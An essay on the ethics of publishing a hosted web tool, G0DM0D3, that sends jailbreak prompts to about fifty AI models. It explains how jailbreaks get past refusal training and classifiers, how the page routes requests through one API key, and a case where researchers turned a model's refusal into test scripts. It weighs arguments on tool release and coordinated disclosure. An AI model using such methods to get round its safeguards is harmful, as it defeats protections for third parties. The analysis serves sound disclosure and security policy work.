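# The ethics of publishing a public web tool that runs jailbreak prompts against AI models

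## What a public jailbreak tool is

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output the provider meant to block. The provider is the company that develops the model and serves it to users. Its safeguards against misuse are training the model to refuse, classifiers, monitoring and limits on access. The word first meant removing the restrictions on mobile phones, such as those running Apple's iOS, according to *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima.

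A jailbreak is usually plain text, so whoever has one can paste it into another window or send it to a friend. Some jailbreaks work for a single request, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, which makes it far more useful to anyone who wants to pass it on.

LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, a Greek magazine article that draws on reporting by the Guardian, mentions several reasons people look for jailbreaks: security, curiosity, annoyance with the companies' filters and, for some, much darker motives. A few do it for a living as red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses before others exploit them. Valen Tagliabue, who appears in both articles, spent much of 2025 working with the AI company Anthropic on the limits of its Claude models. When he breaks a model, he tells the company that made it. David McCarthy, in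 San José, runs a group of nearly 9,000 jailbreakers who swap techniques.

A public jailbreak tool automates part of this work and makes it available to anyone. The host is the person or organization that puts the tool online and keeps it running. Such tools are a type of offensive security tool, which is software that carries out attacks. Developers publish this software for testers, but criminals can use it too.

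### Safeguards, and who controls them

In refusal training, which happens during a model's development, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests until declining becomes its most likely response. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it outputs. The resulting refusal is a tendency rather than a lock, so a request in a form that the training did not cover may not trigger it.

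A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. It can catch an answer that the model should have refused to give, and the provider can replace the classifier without retraining the model. Classifiers also make mistakes, but if a service uses one alongside a model trained to refuse, a jailbreak has to get past both. Nobody can work out in advance which prompts will succeed. LiFO describes the path from prompt to answer as largely a black box, which it gives as the reason companies need people like Tagliabue to test prompts.

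The value of either safeguard depends on who runs the model. A commercial model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an account or an API (a connection that lets other software send it requests). If a jailbreak spreads, the provider can retrain the model, tighten the classifier or close accounts, and the change reaches every user. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open model. A downloaded copy includes the model's trained refusals but not a classifier that runs on the developer's servers, and the developer cannot repair or recall that copy.

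OpenAI released two open models, GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-OSS-20b, in August 2025. It said it had put the larger one through "worst-case fine-tuning" in biology and cybersecurity, which means training the model towards misuse to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. This was a sensible test, because an open model can't be recalled after release. Gülen reported in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, got past the models' safeguards within hours. Software now exists that edits the refusals out of an open model's weights, so a jailbreak isn't strictly necessary, as PT Security noted in *A tool for bypassing LLM censorship has been released publicly* (2026).

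The distinction between open and commercial models is not always sharp in practice. Many people use open models through a company that runs them on its own servers, and that company can cut off a user just as the provider of a commercial model can. But the user can then download the weights and run the model themselves, if they have a strong enough computer.

### Five kinds of release

Arguments about "publishing jailbreaks" tend to run together five things that ask very different amounts of the person who receives them.

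A research paper on a weakness describes a class of attack and reports how often it worked against which models. If the paper omits the prompts, a reader who wants to use the attack has to rebuild it. An archive supplies the prompts, so anyone who can copy and paste can use them. But some stop working when a provider updates its model, and visitors have to try them to find out which.

Another kind of tool is code that a tester installs. PyRIT, from Microsoft, is a Python toolkit for identifying risks in AI systems, and garak, from Nvidia, is an open-source vulnerability scanner for language models. The industry accepts both. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the two companies were contributing them to the alliance in August 2026. The alliance's members include Intel, Visa and BlackRock. A tester connects the software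 to a model and gets back a record of which attacks succeeded. This suits someone who is responsible for a system and wants to know how it fails, but it is a roundabout way to get a single forbidden answer.

A contest site gives the public a target and a set of rules. Some of the large AI companies funded one such contest, HackAPrompt, and 30,000 people took part within a year, according to To Vima. Entrants have permission to attack. The organisers choose the models, decide what counts as success and receive the entries, so a new attack first reaches people who can do something about it.

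Most of those conditions don't apply to a hosted page. Its author has already loaded the attack prompts, so a visitor types a request in ordinary language and the page sends it to the models. The page can run without the providers' agreement and without anyone reading the results.

The table below roughly compares the barriers. The figures in the last row come from users' accounts of one hosted page, and the other rows are estimates for a visitor with an ordinary computer.

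| Kind of release | Skill | Money | Time to a first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper describing a weakness | Enough to rebuild an attack from a description | Usually none | Days, if ever |
| Archive of prompts | Copying and pasting | None beyond access to a model | Minutes, plus trial and error |
| Installable code (PyRIT, garak) | A command line, some Python, and the judgement to read the results | None for the software; calls to paid models cost extra | Hours |
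| Contest site | Little to enter, a great deal to win | Usually none | Minutes to start, far longer to place |
| Hosted page (G0DM0D3) | Typing a question and pasting in a key | From nothing to several dollars a run | About a minute, with the key in hand |

### G0DM0D3

G0DM0D3 appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 25 March 2026, according to *What Is G0DM0D3*, a guide by Verdent, a company that sells coding software. A public copy runs at godmod3.ai. Its author is the same Pliny, who works under a pseudonym and whose account is named elder-plinius. Latent Space's podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* introduces him as a leader of BT6, a collective of 28 "white-hat" hackers (those who claim to break systems to help their owners) strongly committed to transparency and open-source security. He had at least one official route open to him, a jailbreaking challenge from Anthropic, but turned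 it down.

The tool's stated purpose varies with the audience. Its tagline on GitHub is "LIBERATED AI CHAT". In the documentation, as Dora quotes it in *What Is G0DM0D3*, Pliny calls it a research framework whose techniques exist "for transparency, reproducibility, and advancing alignment research". He argues that comparing a model that refuses a question with one that answers it in full shows where the safety layer ends and the capability begins.

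Dora, who writes for the blog of WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, maintains in a second piece, *Godmod3 AI Explained*, that the part of the tool built for attacking safeguards is for controlled research and is "not a content-bypass tool". Verdent concedes that some of the tool's functions exist to get past safety classifiers, and that an attacker would want the same outputs a researcher wants. Verdent's description is more accurate. Many visitors will only want to see which of several models answers best, and the page does that well. But it is also a jailbreak tool in the ordinary sense, and its author's good intentions do not change what it does when other people use it.

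The page sends each request from the visitor's browser to OpenRouter, which forwards it to whichever company runs the model. The page itself contains no AI model. OpenRouter is an intermediary that offers access to many models through one key and one bill. The visitor signs up there, obtains an API key (a string of characters that identifies the account to charge) and pastes it into the page. SourcePulse's *G0DM0D3*, a summary written four days after the project appeared, counts more than fifty models, including Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and open models such as Llama. One prompt can go to as many as 51 at once. Some descriptions say 55, a figure Verdent traces to the project's own introduction, but the actual run stopped at 51.

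The host charges nothing. Dora paid a few cents to run a prompt on ten models, and estimates that a full run with expensive models can cost several dollars. Verdent says the tool won't work without a funded account, but that appears to be wrong. Willison (2025) described free models on OpenRouter in *llm-openrouter 0.4*, and liked them because students in his workshops could start without setting up billing. In April 2026, Dora counted about 29 free models, typically limited to 20 requests a minute and 200 a day, with no credit card required.

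The free models that Dora lists by name are DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 Coder and several versions of Gemma, all of which are open. So a visitor who pays nothing mostly gets quick access to models they could already download. Using the paid commercial models requires credit with OpenRouter.

Accounts differ on what the page records about its visitors. According to SourcePulse, in March 2026 the page sent telemetry (automatic reports on how people use the software) unless the visitor switched it off. Verdent says that nothing goes to G0DM0D3's infrastructure, and Dora says that a copy on one's own computer sends nothing unless the user agrees to share data. SourcePulse deserves somewhat more weight, if only because its summary is the earliest and Verdent's guide names the wrong licence at one point. Pliny may have changed the setting since, or Verdent and Dora may have meant only chats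 and keys, which on every account stay in the visitor's browser. Storing them there limits what the host holds, but it does not hide requests from OpenRouter or from the company whose model answers them.

G0DM0D3 also had an opt-in public dataset. SourcePulse lists the feature with a warning that it published, after anonymisation, everything participating users typed and everything the models replied. Dora reports that by April 2026 the hosted page did not have this feature, and only people who ran the project's optional server themselves could turn it on. Any description of G0DM0D3's data collection therefore needs to specify the version and date.

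Pliny released the code under AGPL-3.0, a licence that lets anyone use, copy and change software if they release their changed versions on the same terms. Businesses that want other terms have to ask him. The whole application is one file that a browser can open directly. Dora took about three minutes to put a copy on the web at her own address, and anyone with the link to a copy like hers can use it with their own key. The original host has no control over such copies. Verdent adds that the file can also work offline if the user connects it to a model on their own computer, with no intermediary or outside provider that could notice how it is used.

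It is hard to say how much godmod3.ai adds to what is already published. Someone used to GitHub could do without it and lose only a few minutes. But most people aren't used to GitHub, and a page that works in a minute will reach some who would never have opened a code repository. The host can also replace prompts that providers have learned to block, while papers and old archives are not updated this way. Pliny's documentation makes users responsible for complying with the law and with providers' terms. But OpenRouter carries the request, the provider still has to deal with whatever its model produces, and anyone hurt by the output had no part in the arrangement.

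## The case for open release and the case for restriction

Security professionals had this argument long before anybody jailbroke a language model. It intensified at the end of 2019 over offensive security tools, when testers and incident responders made most of the points people now make for and against pages like godmod3.ai. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a blog post in favour of publishing, describes the debate as already old and identifies earlier versions in disputes over encryption, software flaws and export controls.

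Not all the old arguments apply to language models, because several depend on how companies repair software, and providers can't repair a model in quite the same way.

### Pliny's reasons for publishing

Pliny, who wrote G0DM0D3, said in VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024) that he intensely dislikes being told he can't do something, and that a new jailbreak feels like a personal victory over all the researchers and resources on the other side. He also had public-spirited reasons. He hoped that his work "spreads awareness about the true capabilities of current AI" and would convince companies that content filters are mostly wasted effort. He also thought that taking the "chains" off AI models might make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. This last reason is the most speculative, and the case for publishing doesn't depend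 on it.

By December 2025 he had gone further. According to Latent Space's summary, he and John V, who helps steer BT6, consider guardrails "security theater" that punishes capability and does nothing for real safety, because open models are close behind the commercial ones. If an open model will answer the same request a few months later, a refusal from Claude does little more than delay the answer. That delay still matters, because misuse of the newest commercial models would add most to what people can already do.

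Pliny also told VentureBeat that responsible red teaming is "the best chance we have at discovering harmful vulnerabilities and patching them". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that filters are futile, and harder still with his remark in the same interview that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks, since a few retries or a couple of changed words would get it working again. If safeguards are worth repairing, a tool that defeats them does some damage until they are repaired. If they aren't, publishing the tool does little damage but doesn't lead to better safeguards either, so its only remaining value is in showing people what state the safeguards are in.

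Another argument for open release concerns liberty. Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on education, responded to another interview with Pliny by asking whether guardrails censor the people who use AI as well as the AI. A handful of companies do decide, mostly on their own, what hundreds of millions of people may ask. But this is a better argument for giving the public a say over the rules than for publishing a tool that bypasses all of them, including those nearly everyone would vote for.

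### The work a finished tool saves

The most common argument for publishing is that attackers already have the methods, so secrecy only keeps them from defenders. Douglas McKee, who directs vulnerability intelligence at the security company Rapid7, made this argument in 2026 in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. (Proof-of-concept code shows that a flaw is real by exploiting it.) He opens with an example that seems to count against him. In December 2025, attackers picked up public code for React2Shell, a flaw in software that runs many websites, and targeted more than 50 organisations within hours.

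He answers that well-resourced groups would have written their own exploit anyway, and defenders would not have known how it worked. Once the code is public, a security company can feed it to an AI model and get rules for detecting the attack within seconds. "We cannot defend against risks we don't know exist," he writes. He admits that "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who run code they don't understand, make exploitation more likely, but he considers them less dangerous than skilled attackers who go undetected.

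He may well be right about software, but a hosted jailbreak page does little for skilled attackers. Someone who already swaps techniques in McCarthy's group doesn't need godmod3.ai. The page makes the most difference to script kiddies, who would otherwise have typed a request, met a refusal and given up.

Richard Bejtlich doubts the argument even for skilled attackers. In *Security community tools help intruders*, written when he was principal security strategist at the network-security company Corelight, he says incident responders frequently find top-tier groups using public tools. Nobody can be sure whether those groups set aside their own software or never had any. Either way, testers have paid for research that the intruders would otherwise have needed to fund themselves. This is awkward for a profession whose mantra, as he recalls it, was to make intrusions more costly for the adversary.

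An ethics case from Santa Clara University describes how two members of Salesforce's own attack-testing team built Meatpistol, a tool that cut the time needed to produce malware from days to seconds. They planned to publish the code after a hacker conference so that other researchers could improve it. Just before the event, an executive told them not to. Their argument for publishing was reasonable, because a company that can test itself in seconds will test more often, but the tool would have saved criminals the same amount of time.

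Bejtlich adds that top-tier groups are few and don't attack everyone, but a published tool also reaches every petty criminal. He also says that public tools make attacks harder to attribute, since everyone uses the same ones. Attribution is less of a problem for a page like G0DM0D3, because OpenRouter can see which account sent a request, whatever prompt the page added to it.

In a comment on the newsletter Venture in Security, Bejtlich wrote that offensive tools benefit only a "security one percent" and are therefore "net negative" for everyone taken together. Miessler's *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control* reproduces a 2018 Gartner finding, raised in the dispute, that 35% of organisations with a chief information officer had no cybersecurity staff. Such organisations are exposed to new attack tools but have no staff who could learn from them.

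Andrew Thompson of the security company Mandiant took the strictest position, writing that releasing such tools to the whole internet had "no viable justification". In a reply that Miessler quotes, the security researcher Amit Serper said that attack teams exist to make defence teams better, and that without a public tool, advanced groups would build something nobody knew about. The best evidence for Serper's side is probably Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from Windows. In *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, scriptjunkie (2019) credits it with pushing Microsoft to build two successive protections against that class of attack. Mimikatz is also good evidence for Thompson's side, because state hackers began using it almost as soon as it came out.

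Miessler, who leans towards publishing, suggests a sensible test. He favours releasing a tool if the people it attacks can learn from it and improve, and is willing to discuss control if they can't. A jailbreak page attacks two groups, and the test gives a different result for each. The model's provider can learn from the page, but a pensioner who receives a fraudulent letter written by a jailbroken model can't learn anything from the prompt behind it.

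Restriction also has practical problems. scriptjunkie points out that the features people would ban as "evasive" also appear in antivirus software, and that criminals get round the sales restrictions on Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool, almost trivially. Bejtlich himself sees no point in asking testers to keep their tools private, and asks only that they publish each tool with ways to detect and block it. A jailbreak host could easily do the same by giving providers the prompts and a description of the resulting traffic.

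In 2026, IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* made a new argument for restraint. In it, Patrick Fussell, who runs attack simulations for the company's X-Force team, says he had thought that sharing among professionals usually did more good than harm if they were careful about how prominently they published. He now doubts that this will remain true. A few years ago, a less experienced attacker who read about a technique still had to set up a lab and debug the failures, which gave defenders time to respond. Now a model trained on the same blog post can do much of that work. Fussell expects leading-edge research to move into invitation-only groups, and thinks researchers will probably stop treating publication as the automatic choice.

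Jailbreak prompts do seem to end up in training data. According to Latent Space, a line of symbols that Pliny puts in his prompts now appears in WhatsApp messages that AI models write, even when nobody asks for it. But a provider can also train a model to recognise published jailbreaks, so training on them could have the effect Fussell fears or the opposite one. The learning delay whose loss he regrets never existed for a hosted page, because its purpose is to let visitors use jailbreaks without first learning how.

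Fussell admits that closed groups would make it harder for newcomers to enter the field and for security vendors to build detections from public research. He counts it as a gain that good techniques would stay effective for longer. That benefits professional testers and their clients, but for everyone else it means that flaws last longer. Not everyone has moved the way he expects. In 2026 Mozilla opened up the scanner from 0DIN, its bug-bounty programme for AI, along with some of the jailbreak techniques that researchers had sold to it. However, those techniques had worked on live systems "before we closed the loop", according to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*.

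McKee thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers and Fussell thinks the opposite, but there may be no general answer. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four expected effects of AI on cyber conflict and finds the field "too multifaceted" for a single verdict. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, reaches a similar view and adds that the advantage varies from tool to tool. So a host has to assess the particular tool rather than rely on a general trend.

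### Proof that outsiders can repeat

A company can play down or ignore a flaw that is reported privately, but it is much harder to deny one that any journalist can reproduce in a minute. The campaign group Privacy International argues in *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* that a working hack is a "counter proof" to a company's claim that its product is secure. The group says it would rather trust a company that has fixed flaws than one that claims to have none.

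SpecterOps, a firm that attacks its clients' systems to test them, makes a similar argument in *A Push Toward Transparency* (2018). It credits open sharing with improving the security of PowerShell, a Windows scripting language that attackers had learned to abuse, and encourages its staff to publish. In June 2026 the firm applied the same policy to AI with *Jailbreaker* (2026), which introduces a free tool that runs jailbreak tests and keeps the evidence. It released the tool because testers were still relying on intuition to decide whether a change of wording had made any difference. The firm reasonably calls the tool defensive, since a tester chooses the target, records each run and can give the record to someone else to check. Testers can do all of this without a web page open to the general public.

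A vivid demonstration can also persuade people of something the demonstrator didn't intend. The newsletter Control Plane reported in 2026 that the US Department of Homeland Security had shown jailbroken AI to members of the House of Representatives. It quoted the commentator Andrew Curran, who took the session as a sign that a push to regulate open-source AI would follow. Legislators who watch a model answer a dreadful question may well conclude that models need more restrictions, which is the opposite of what Pliny wants.

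Outsiders need a way to check claims about jailbreaks. In June 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Kate Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, on the supposed jailbreak that had led the US government to put an export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Researchers had given the model code with known flaws and asked for a security review, and it refused. They then asked it to repair the code and, through several manual steps, turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Willison and Moussouris both find it absurd to treat this as a dangerous jailbreak. They seem to be right, since repairing flawed code is what defenders want a model to do. A plain account of what the researchers had asked for and received exposed the weakness of the claim. A paper can include such an account, so the episode is a stronger argument against secret evidence than for a hosted tool.

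The complaint that official channels leave outsiders dependent on the company's word is harder to answer. Pliny sat out Anthropic's $30,000 challenge after disputes that, according to Latent Space, involved interface bugs, faulty judging and changing success criteria. He also wanted the contest data to be open. BT6 has made this a rule and isn't interested in work whose data it can't release. He has a point, because if only the company holds the records, nobody else can tell whether it judged the entries fairly. scriptjunkie adds that public code lets people without money or connections learn the trade and show what they can do. However, publishing the records after a contest ends would address the complaint about judging, and installable tools like garak or Jailbreaker would give newcomers plenty to learn from.

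Secrecy can protect reputations as well as users. scriptjunkie predicts that companies would mostly abuse a ban on new attack techniques to stop people disclosing flaws in their products. Academics have reputations to protect too. Carlini wrote *Why I attack* (2024) in response to Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, who had criticised him on a public Discord server with 15,000 members. Carlini had broken several defences from Zhao's group, including Glaze, which alters artists' images so that AI models can't learn from them. He admits that he attacks systems because he likes puzzles, but he also thinks the work matters because "you can't fix something if you don't know it's broken".

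A famous jailbreak also brings its publisher followers, speaking invitations and contract work, so the reasons people give for publishing attacks deserve scrutiny. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, examined 15 prototypes that use language models for hacking. Ten came with public code. Nine were justified in their papers on the grounds that defenders must prepare, and three were described as too crude to be dangerous. One paper reported that its system let models complete a multistage attack in five of ten test environments, but reassured readers in its ethics section that the system had only a few capabilities. The claim that defenders must prepare is easy to make and gives readers almost no information about whether defenders can.

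Happe and Cito favour openness. They would release general-purpose tools but report any specific flaws privately first. G0DM0D3 includes both a general-purpose tool, which sends one request to many models and compares the answers, and a set of prompts that are specific attacks. Under their rule, Pliny could publish the comparison tool at once but should tell the providers about new prompts before adding them.

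### What attackers and defenders would have had anyway

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and fake reviews in bulk. Critics responded with arguments from computer security, and two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that the critics relied too heavily on computer security arguments. They agree that publishing software flaws often favours defenders, but for reasons that may not hold in AI.

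The framework breaks the problem into factors about attackers and defenders, which anyone can check for a given release. It covers deliberate misuse and protection against it, but not benefits such as scientific progress or public scrutiny of laboratories, so a release could do badly on every factor and still be worthwhile.

Shevlane and Dafoe begin with what they call counterfactual possession, which means having the knowledge even if nobody publishes it. A would-be attacker might discover it alone or get it from other attackers. Both are fairly easy with jailbreaks, which need no laboratory. The software analogy holds well here. Shevlane and Dafoe give the constant supply of software flaws as one reason that publishing them does little harm, and jailbreaks also seem to be in constant supply.

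Researchers often add that if they don't publish, somebody else soon will. For example, the security firm TrustedSec released its exploit for a flaw in Citrix software after another group had already published one, according to the show notes of a 2020 podcast, *2020-009-Dave Kennedy, Offensive Tool release (Part 1)*. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this as an excuse, because if everyone publishes because others will, nobody is responsible. They say a researcher should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

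They apply the same rule to the excuse that a publication adds only a little to the existing literature. That seems too strict, because attackers already have the prompts in a public archive, whereas a claim about what others will do is only a prediction. A host who loads only old, public prompts makes them more convenient to use, while adding a new universal jailbreak gives most visitors an ability they could not otherwise have had. The tool's counterfactual uplift is the difference between what people can do with it and what they could have done without it.

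The next factor is whether attackers can understand and apply what they receive. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a publication but not to manage without it. For a difficult scientific paper, this zone contains a few well-trained people. Ready-made exploit code widens it to include people with very little skill, which they call the "script kiddie" case, and a hosted jailbreak page widens it about as far as possible.

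But someone who gets an answer from a model may need more than that answer to do harm. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication contains everything that the harmful act requires, and with jailbreaks this depends on the request. A fraudulent email is ready to send once the model has written it. Someone with instructions for a weapon still needs materials, skill and time, and the instructions may be wrong in ways that a beginner can't spot. A page that gets past the same safeguards for everyone could therefore help fraudsters a good deal and people trying to build weapons rather little, though how much criminals have gained in practice is an empirical question.

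A publication can help defenders by suggesting a fix or by alerting them to a problem. A warning that models can be jailbroken has little value now, since everyone in the field knows it. A specific prompt is more useful, provided that the provider didn't already have it. Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that large technology companies, with their many AI researchers, are the defenders most likely to have found such things independently.

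A provider can also use a prompt just as well if someone emails it. The defenders who gain most from a public page are those without a research team, such as a small firm choosing which of several models to build its customer service on. There may be many such defenders. But the firm needs to test its own product with its own instructions and filters, and G0DM0D3 tests only the bare models.

### Whether a fix exists and whether it spreads

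Programmers can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and spreads by automatic update, or takes effect immediately if the flaw was on a website. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this is why publishing software flaws usually works out well, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare. They contrast this with a case in which locksmiths called a researcher irresponsible for publishing a weakness in master-key systems in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could use the weakness to work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

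Carlini bases his practice on the same difference. If the owner of a system can fix a flaw, he reports it and waits. He gave OpenAI 90 days to fix a flaw that let him extract training data from ChatGPT. If nobody can fix it, he publishes immediately, because waiting only adds victims. He didn't wait with Glaze because artists who had already posted protected images couldn't protect them again, and every day of delay would have led more artists to rely on a defence that didn't work.

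Jailbreaks of commercial models are partly fixable. A provider can block a particular prompt, and the fix spreads more easily than a software patch because users don't have to install anything. Under Carlini's rule, the finder should therefore report the jailbreak first. But blocking one prompt doesn't fix the gaps in the model's refusal training. Carlini still publishes in such cases, once the owner has fixed the specific flaw, so that others can learn about the general one.

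Carlini's rule may not justify publishing jailbreaks of open models at once. The rule seems to apply because these jailbreaks are like the master keys, in that developers can't reach the copies people have downloaded. But Carlini published the attack on Glaze because artists could respond by no longer trusting it. The victims of a jailbroken open model are mostly third parties who never chose to use it and can't act on the news.

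A closer case of his dates from his first year as a student at Berkeley, when he found a way to change other students' enrolment. He kept it from the public for years because students couldn't stop using the system and going public wouldn't have reduced the harm. By contrast, some people can act on news about an open model, such as a developer deciding whether to release the next one. They need to know that the attack works and how often, which they can learn from a paper.

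A hosted page that compares many models raises a further problem that has no good parallel in software. A Windows patch makes people who run Windows safer, but someone who wants a forbidden answer usually doesn't care which model gives it. When one provider blocks a prompt, the page can still show which of the other fifty models will answer, so the visitor only has to get past the weakest safeguards among the models capable enough to help. A fix has to spread across competing companies, and to open models that nobody can update, before it stops a determined visitor. A provider that repairs its own model still protects its reputation and keeps the most capable systems out of reach, which could matter a great deal for the most dangerous requests.

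Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are on average harder to patch than software. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which worked because people sensibly treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. This reasoning is more relevant to what people do with a model's output than to the jailbreak itself, which is a fault in a system that one company may control completely. Their pessimism therefore applies more to open models than to commercial ones.

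The framework also recommends comparing different ways to publish the same knowledge, which is probably its most useful advice for a host. A paper that describes a new jailbreak in general terms gives providers and researchers most of what they need. Hosting the working prompt also helps some small firms and curious people, but it helps every unskilled attacker too. For new prompts against commercial models, the added harm seems to outweigh the added benefit. For old prompts that have circulated for months, on open models that anyone can download, hosting makes so little difference that the argument hardly matters.

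### When each person decides alone

Caudill (2020), in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, lists questions that a host could work through before releasing a tool, such as whether an average attacker could manage without it, whether releasing it will bring a patch sooner, and whether there is a way to protect users without giving attackers full information. He insists that only consequences count and that good intentions don't make a harmful release ethical. He also acknowledges that the consequences are hard to weigh. He once published the mistakes in a piece of ransomware, which showed defenders a possible way to recover encrypted data but could also have helped the ransomware's author correct them, and he is "still not sure" whether that was right.

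Even if everyone is as careful as Caudill, too much may be released when each person decides alone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that if several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each follows their own judgement, somebody will take it more often than is best.

Suppose ten people could each publish a certain jailbreak tool, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each person judges the matter independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe. The tool stays private only if all ten judge correctly, because anyone can copy it once one person releases it. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is therefore 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

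| People able to publish | Chance of release if each errs 10% of the time | Chance of release if each errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

More care from each person lowers the risk, but a larger number of people can cancel that out. A hundred people who are each wrong 1% of the time produce almost the same risk of at least one mistake as ten who are each wrong 10% of the time. Many people could put up a jailbreak page. The Discord community around Pliny alone has some 40,000 members, according to Latent Space, though most have presumably never thought of hosting one.

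Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, introduces the curse through auctions, where the winner is the person who valued the item most and so quite likely overvalued it. Similarly, someone about to publish what nine others have kept private should wonder whether the others know something he doesn't. Their silence is strong evidence against publishing if they considered it and decided not to, but hardly any evidence if they were busy or their employers wouldn't let them.

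Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy, which discourages people from acting alone. If publishing required votes from at least six of the ten, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 65% to about 0.015%. Requiring everyone's consent, however, creates the opposite problem. If the tool were beneficial and each person had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there would be a 65% chance that somebody blocked it. A provider that wanted to keep its failures out of public view would also have a motive to use a veto.

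*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, goes further and defends acting alone. It quotes the philosophers' admission that history doesn't clearly support their principle, since mavericks opposed by their contemporaries began much of what people now call progress. The 2013 version of their paper conceded that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church. The reply also notes that social pressure, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways already hold people back, so a further rule against acting alone could do more harm than good. It concludes that those who want to stop something should argue from specific harms.

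That is fair, and one can name specific harms from a jailbreak page. The deterrents in the reply are also weak here. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that no provider had ever banned him, that he had received some warnings and that the companies seemed "quite impressed". His community admires him for publishing, so even if ordinary social pressure usually keeps people from acting alone too often, it isn't doing so here.

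The arithmetic depends on independent judgements. If all ten people rely on the same mistaken belief, they all err together, and the chance of a bad release stays at 10%. But then a vote wouldn't help either. Schubert (2022) lists group decisions, deliberation with others and deference to others' beliefs as the usual remedies for the curse. BT6 could easily hold a vote before a release, but its members would learn little about whether the release was safe, because people who join a group devoted to radical transparency are likely to lean the same way. Pliny would learn more from two or three people who know the subject, have no stake in a provider's reputation and expect to disagree with him.

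## Telling model providers before publishing

Security researchers have a long-established compromise between publishing an attack and keeping it private, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately, allows a set time for repair and then publishes. The agreed period of silence is called an embargo. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled software flaws this way since 1988. It arranges repairs among the affected companies and then publishes advisories.

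*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues for something similar for AI models. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release.

The compromise needs both a private report and a publication date. The report gives the company time to repair the flaw before publication reveals it to criminals. The date gives the company a reason to use that time, because without one the finder is only asking a favour.

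Pliny began sharing his techniques publicly after several companies ignored his private warnings, according to a Time report cited in Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026). If that is right, G0DM0D3 exists partly because private reporting didn't work, and it is fair to ask him to report first only if someone will read the report.

### Notifying several providers at once

Coordinated disclosure is simplest when one person finds one flaw in one company's product. A page that sends the same prompt to about fifty models makes every step harder.

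Before adding a new prompt, the host should use the tool to find out which models it works on. The host should then send a report to each company that developed an affected model, and to any company that serves an affected open model from its own servers, since that company can filter requests even if it didn't train the model. Telling only the largest provider is not enough. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The host should also send all the reports on the same day. Otherwise, the first provider to announce a fix may reveal the method while the others are still vulnerable.

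A useful report needs more than the prompt and the name of the model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version, how the person reached the model (through a website, an API or another company's product) and the location, because laws differ. Claude, for example, has many versions and modes, and a jailbreak may work in only some of them. A host should add how often the prompt succeeded and when it will go public. Recipients say they need to know about publication plans to decide what to handle first, but only two of the forms in the survey, those of CERT/CC and Google, include a question about them.

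A report to a model provider should contain as little harmful output as possible. A redacted screenshot is usually enough to show that a jailbreak works. Possessing sexual images of children may be a crime even when they are kept as evidence, so a finder should report such cases to the appropriate authorities and not attach the images to a report to the provider.

Under the older norms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, an embargo lasted a few months, and the finder could still tell other affected parties privately in the meantime. The 90 days that Carlini gave OpenAI fit this pattern. Blocking a single prompt should take much less time, while retraining a model may take more. When several providers are affected, deciding which ones to wait for is harder than choosing the length of the embargo. Suppose ten providers each have an independent 90% chance of finishing within 90 days. The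 chance that all ten finish is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a host who waited for all of them would usually miss the date, and one idle company could postpone publication indefinitely. The most sensible rule seems to be a fixed date for all, with a short extension for any provider that can show it is working on a repair.

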